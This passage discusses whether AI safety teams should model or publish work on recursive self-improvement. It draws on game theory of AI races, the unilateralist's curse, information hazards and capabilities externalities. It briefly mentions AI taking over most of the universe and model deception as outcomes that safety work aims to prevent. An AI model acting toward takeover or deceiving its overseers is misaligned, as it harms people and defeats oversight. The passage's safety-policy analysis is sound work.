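Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two parties, each deciding whether to start RSI. (Conitzer treats this as pressing a button, a simplification, since companies may slide into RSI gradually.) A party that starts RSI gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both parties. The outcome depends on r and on whether a second RSI process adds to the danger. The ranges in this table follow from Conitzer's payoffs.

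| Expected damage (r) | A second process doubles the damage | A second process adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| Above 1 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does |

The middle row on the left is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each party does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had. Conitzer shows that the AI race, which is often described this way, fits the description only for a limited range of risk. Someone who thinks RSI is extremely dangerous, and that each new process adds to the danger, should conclude that starting is foolish even for a selfish company.

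In the bottom right-hand case, a single RSI process is enough to cause the whole disaster. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but if one will light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, and the parties can escape the bad outcome if each becomes confident that the other will hold back. Conitzer suggests that companies could end up in the bad outcome through habit, because they expect everyone to keep pushing ahead as before.

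Information about a rival can change a party's best choice in this game. Suppose r is 1.5, as in Conitzer's example. A party that starts loses 0.5 whatever the other does. A party that holds back loses 1.5 if the other starts and nothing if it doesn't. Starting is therefore the better choice for a party that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to start. A credible warning that a rival is about to launch RSI could raise that estimate from 20% to 50% and so cause a launch, while evidence that the rival has paused could lower the estimate and prevent one.

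Learning that RSI is more dangerous also helps. If r is 3 instead of 1.5, a party should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to start. But a model of the feedback loop provides little information about r, because it estimates how fast AI would improve, while the damage depends on what the resulting AI would do.

Conitzer considers this the larger gap. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to making sure AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the participants disagreed because they pictured different outcomes: a stronger version of today's AI, an AI that acts independently in the physical world, or one whose thinking people can't follow at all. Even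 with a precise value for the loop gain, they would not have known which of these to prepare for.

### When any one person can publish

If several people know the results of a detailed model, the decision to publish may fall to whoever is most optimistic about publishing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any member of a group can act alone and everyone wants what is best for the world. Each member estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive, so a harmful action will be taken if just one member mistakenly estimates its value as positive.

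Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A single person would wrongly act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts rises to about 50% in a group of four and 58% in a group of five, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

One of the paper's historical cases resembles the problem of publishing a model. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy fuelled the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it, overriding those governments' judgment. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether this was a mistake.

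They recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. Members of the group can discuss the decision, defer to a shared procedure, or demand a larger margin before acting. If the true values vary around zero about as much as the errors do, each of four people should act only when their estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the error. In the worked example, the benefit exceeded the cost by 0.035 points. If four people could each publish a model, and their estimates were typically off by 0.1 points, none of them should publish on that margin.

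Two features of RSI research weaken the unilateralist's curse. People who worked on the same model with the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a fourth member to their group increases the danger less than adding a fourth independent judge would. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their results secret, so they are at least as likely to publish too little as too much.

The curse also works in reverse when a company, an evaluator and a government agency can each veto publication. The most pessimistic of them then decides, and useful warnings may never be published. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop others from acting. The public may benefit when someone acts alone, such as an employee who reveals that a company has crossed its safety threshold.

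A sensible rule could therefore require wide agreement before anyone publishes a model's ranking of bottlenecks, since publication can't be undone and helps every rival facing the same bottlenecks. But no single party should be able to veto a warning that progress is about to accelerate, since the warning reveals much less about method and blocking it can be just as irreversible.

### Safety research that also advances capabilities

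The dispute over modelling RSI belongs to a wider one about knowledge that can do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Several of Bostrom's categories apply to models of RSI:

- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the measured return on each type of experiment.
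- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone, such as training models specifically for AI research.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at one possibility among many, even if it is already public. A ranking of known bottlenecks does exactly this.
- A *template hazard* comes from providing an example to copy, such as an account of how a successful company organises its research.

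Bostrom's paper lists the harms knowledge can cause without weighing them against its benefits, so it can't settle whether to build a model. It also warns that secrecy can backfire, because a rival who notices somebody hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Competitors who see a heavily redacted section on bottlenecks may infer that bottlenecks are worth studying.

Bostrom also discusses a country that leads in military technology but can't stop its discoveries from leaking. If a larger lead makes them leak faster, research mainly pushes both sides towards more destructive weapons. The leader may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. By the same reasoning, a leading AI developer whose methods spread quickly would gain little lasting advantage from a model of recursive self-improvement that sped up its work, and could give up the acceleration without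 losing much.

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika raise a related concern about safety research in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). Work intended to make AI safer can also make it more capable, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. They want researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities, which is a stricter test than whether the work helps safety. The best argument for this test is that companies already have strong commercial reasons to fund capabilities. Safety researchers are few, so they do the most good by working on problems that nobody else has a reason to solve.

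Critics can answer that the most useful knowledge about AI tends to help with both safety and capabilities. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which makes models better at following their users' wishes and also made chatbots much easier to sell. If safety researchers avoided all work with such side effects, they would have to stop studying the systems they most need to understand.

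In 2023 researchers had a version of this argument about interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out the considerations in a forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* The case for publishing is that open work attracts more researchers, lets outsiders find mistakes, and may one day reveal deception in a powerful model. The case for caution is that somebody who understands how a network works may see how to build a better one. For example, the designers of H3, a 2022 language-model architecture, tested their ideas on a task based on induction heads, a mechanism interpretability researchers had found in existing models.

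The case for caution is stronger for a detailed model of RSI than for interpretability research. An interpretability finding has to lead to a new design before it speeds anything up, whereas a manager can use a ranking of bottlenecks directly to decide what to fix. The case for publishing is also weaker, because much of the model describes one company, and outsiders can't check the results without that company's records.

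However, a safety team has more control over this externality than an interpretability researcher does. Interpretability researchers usually can't predict which discovery about a neural network will inspire a better design, but a safety team can choose which parts of a research process to model. Suppose that leaving out how compute is divided among research areas would lower the model's chance of changing a decision from 5% to 4% and halve the acceleration from 42 days to 21. The average benefit would fall from 0.15 to 0.12 points, while the harm from acceleration would fall from 0.115 to 0.058. The coarser model would give less warning, but it would be better to build because its net benefit would be almost twice as large.
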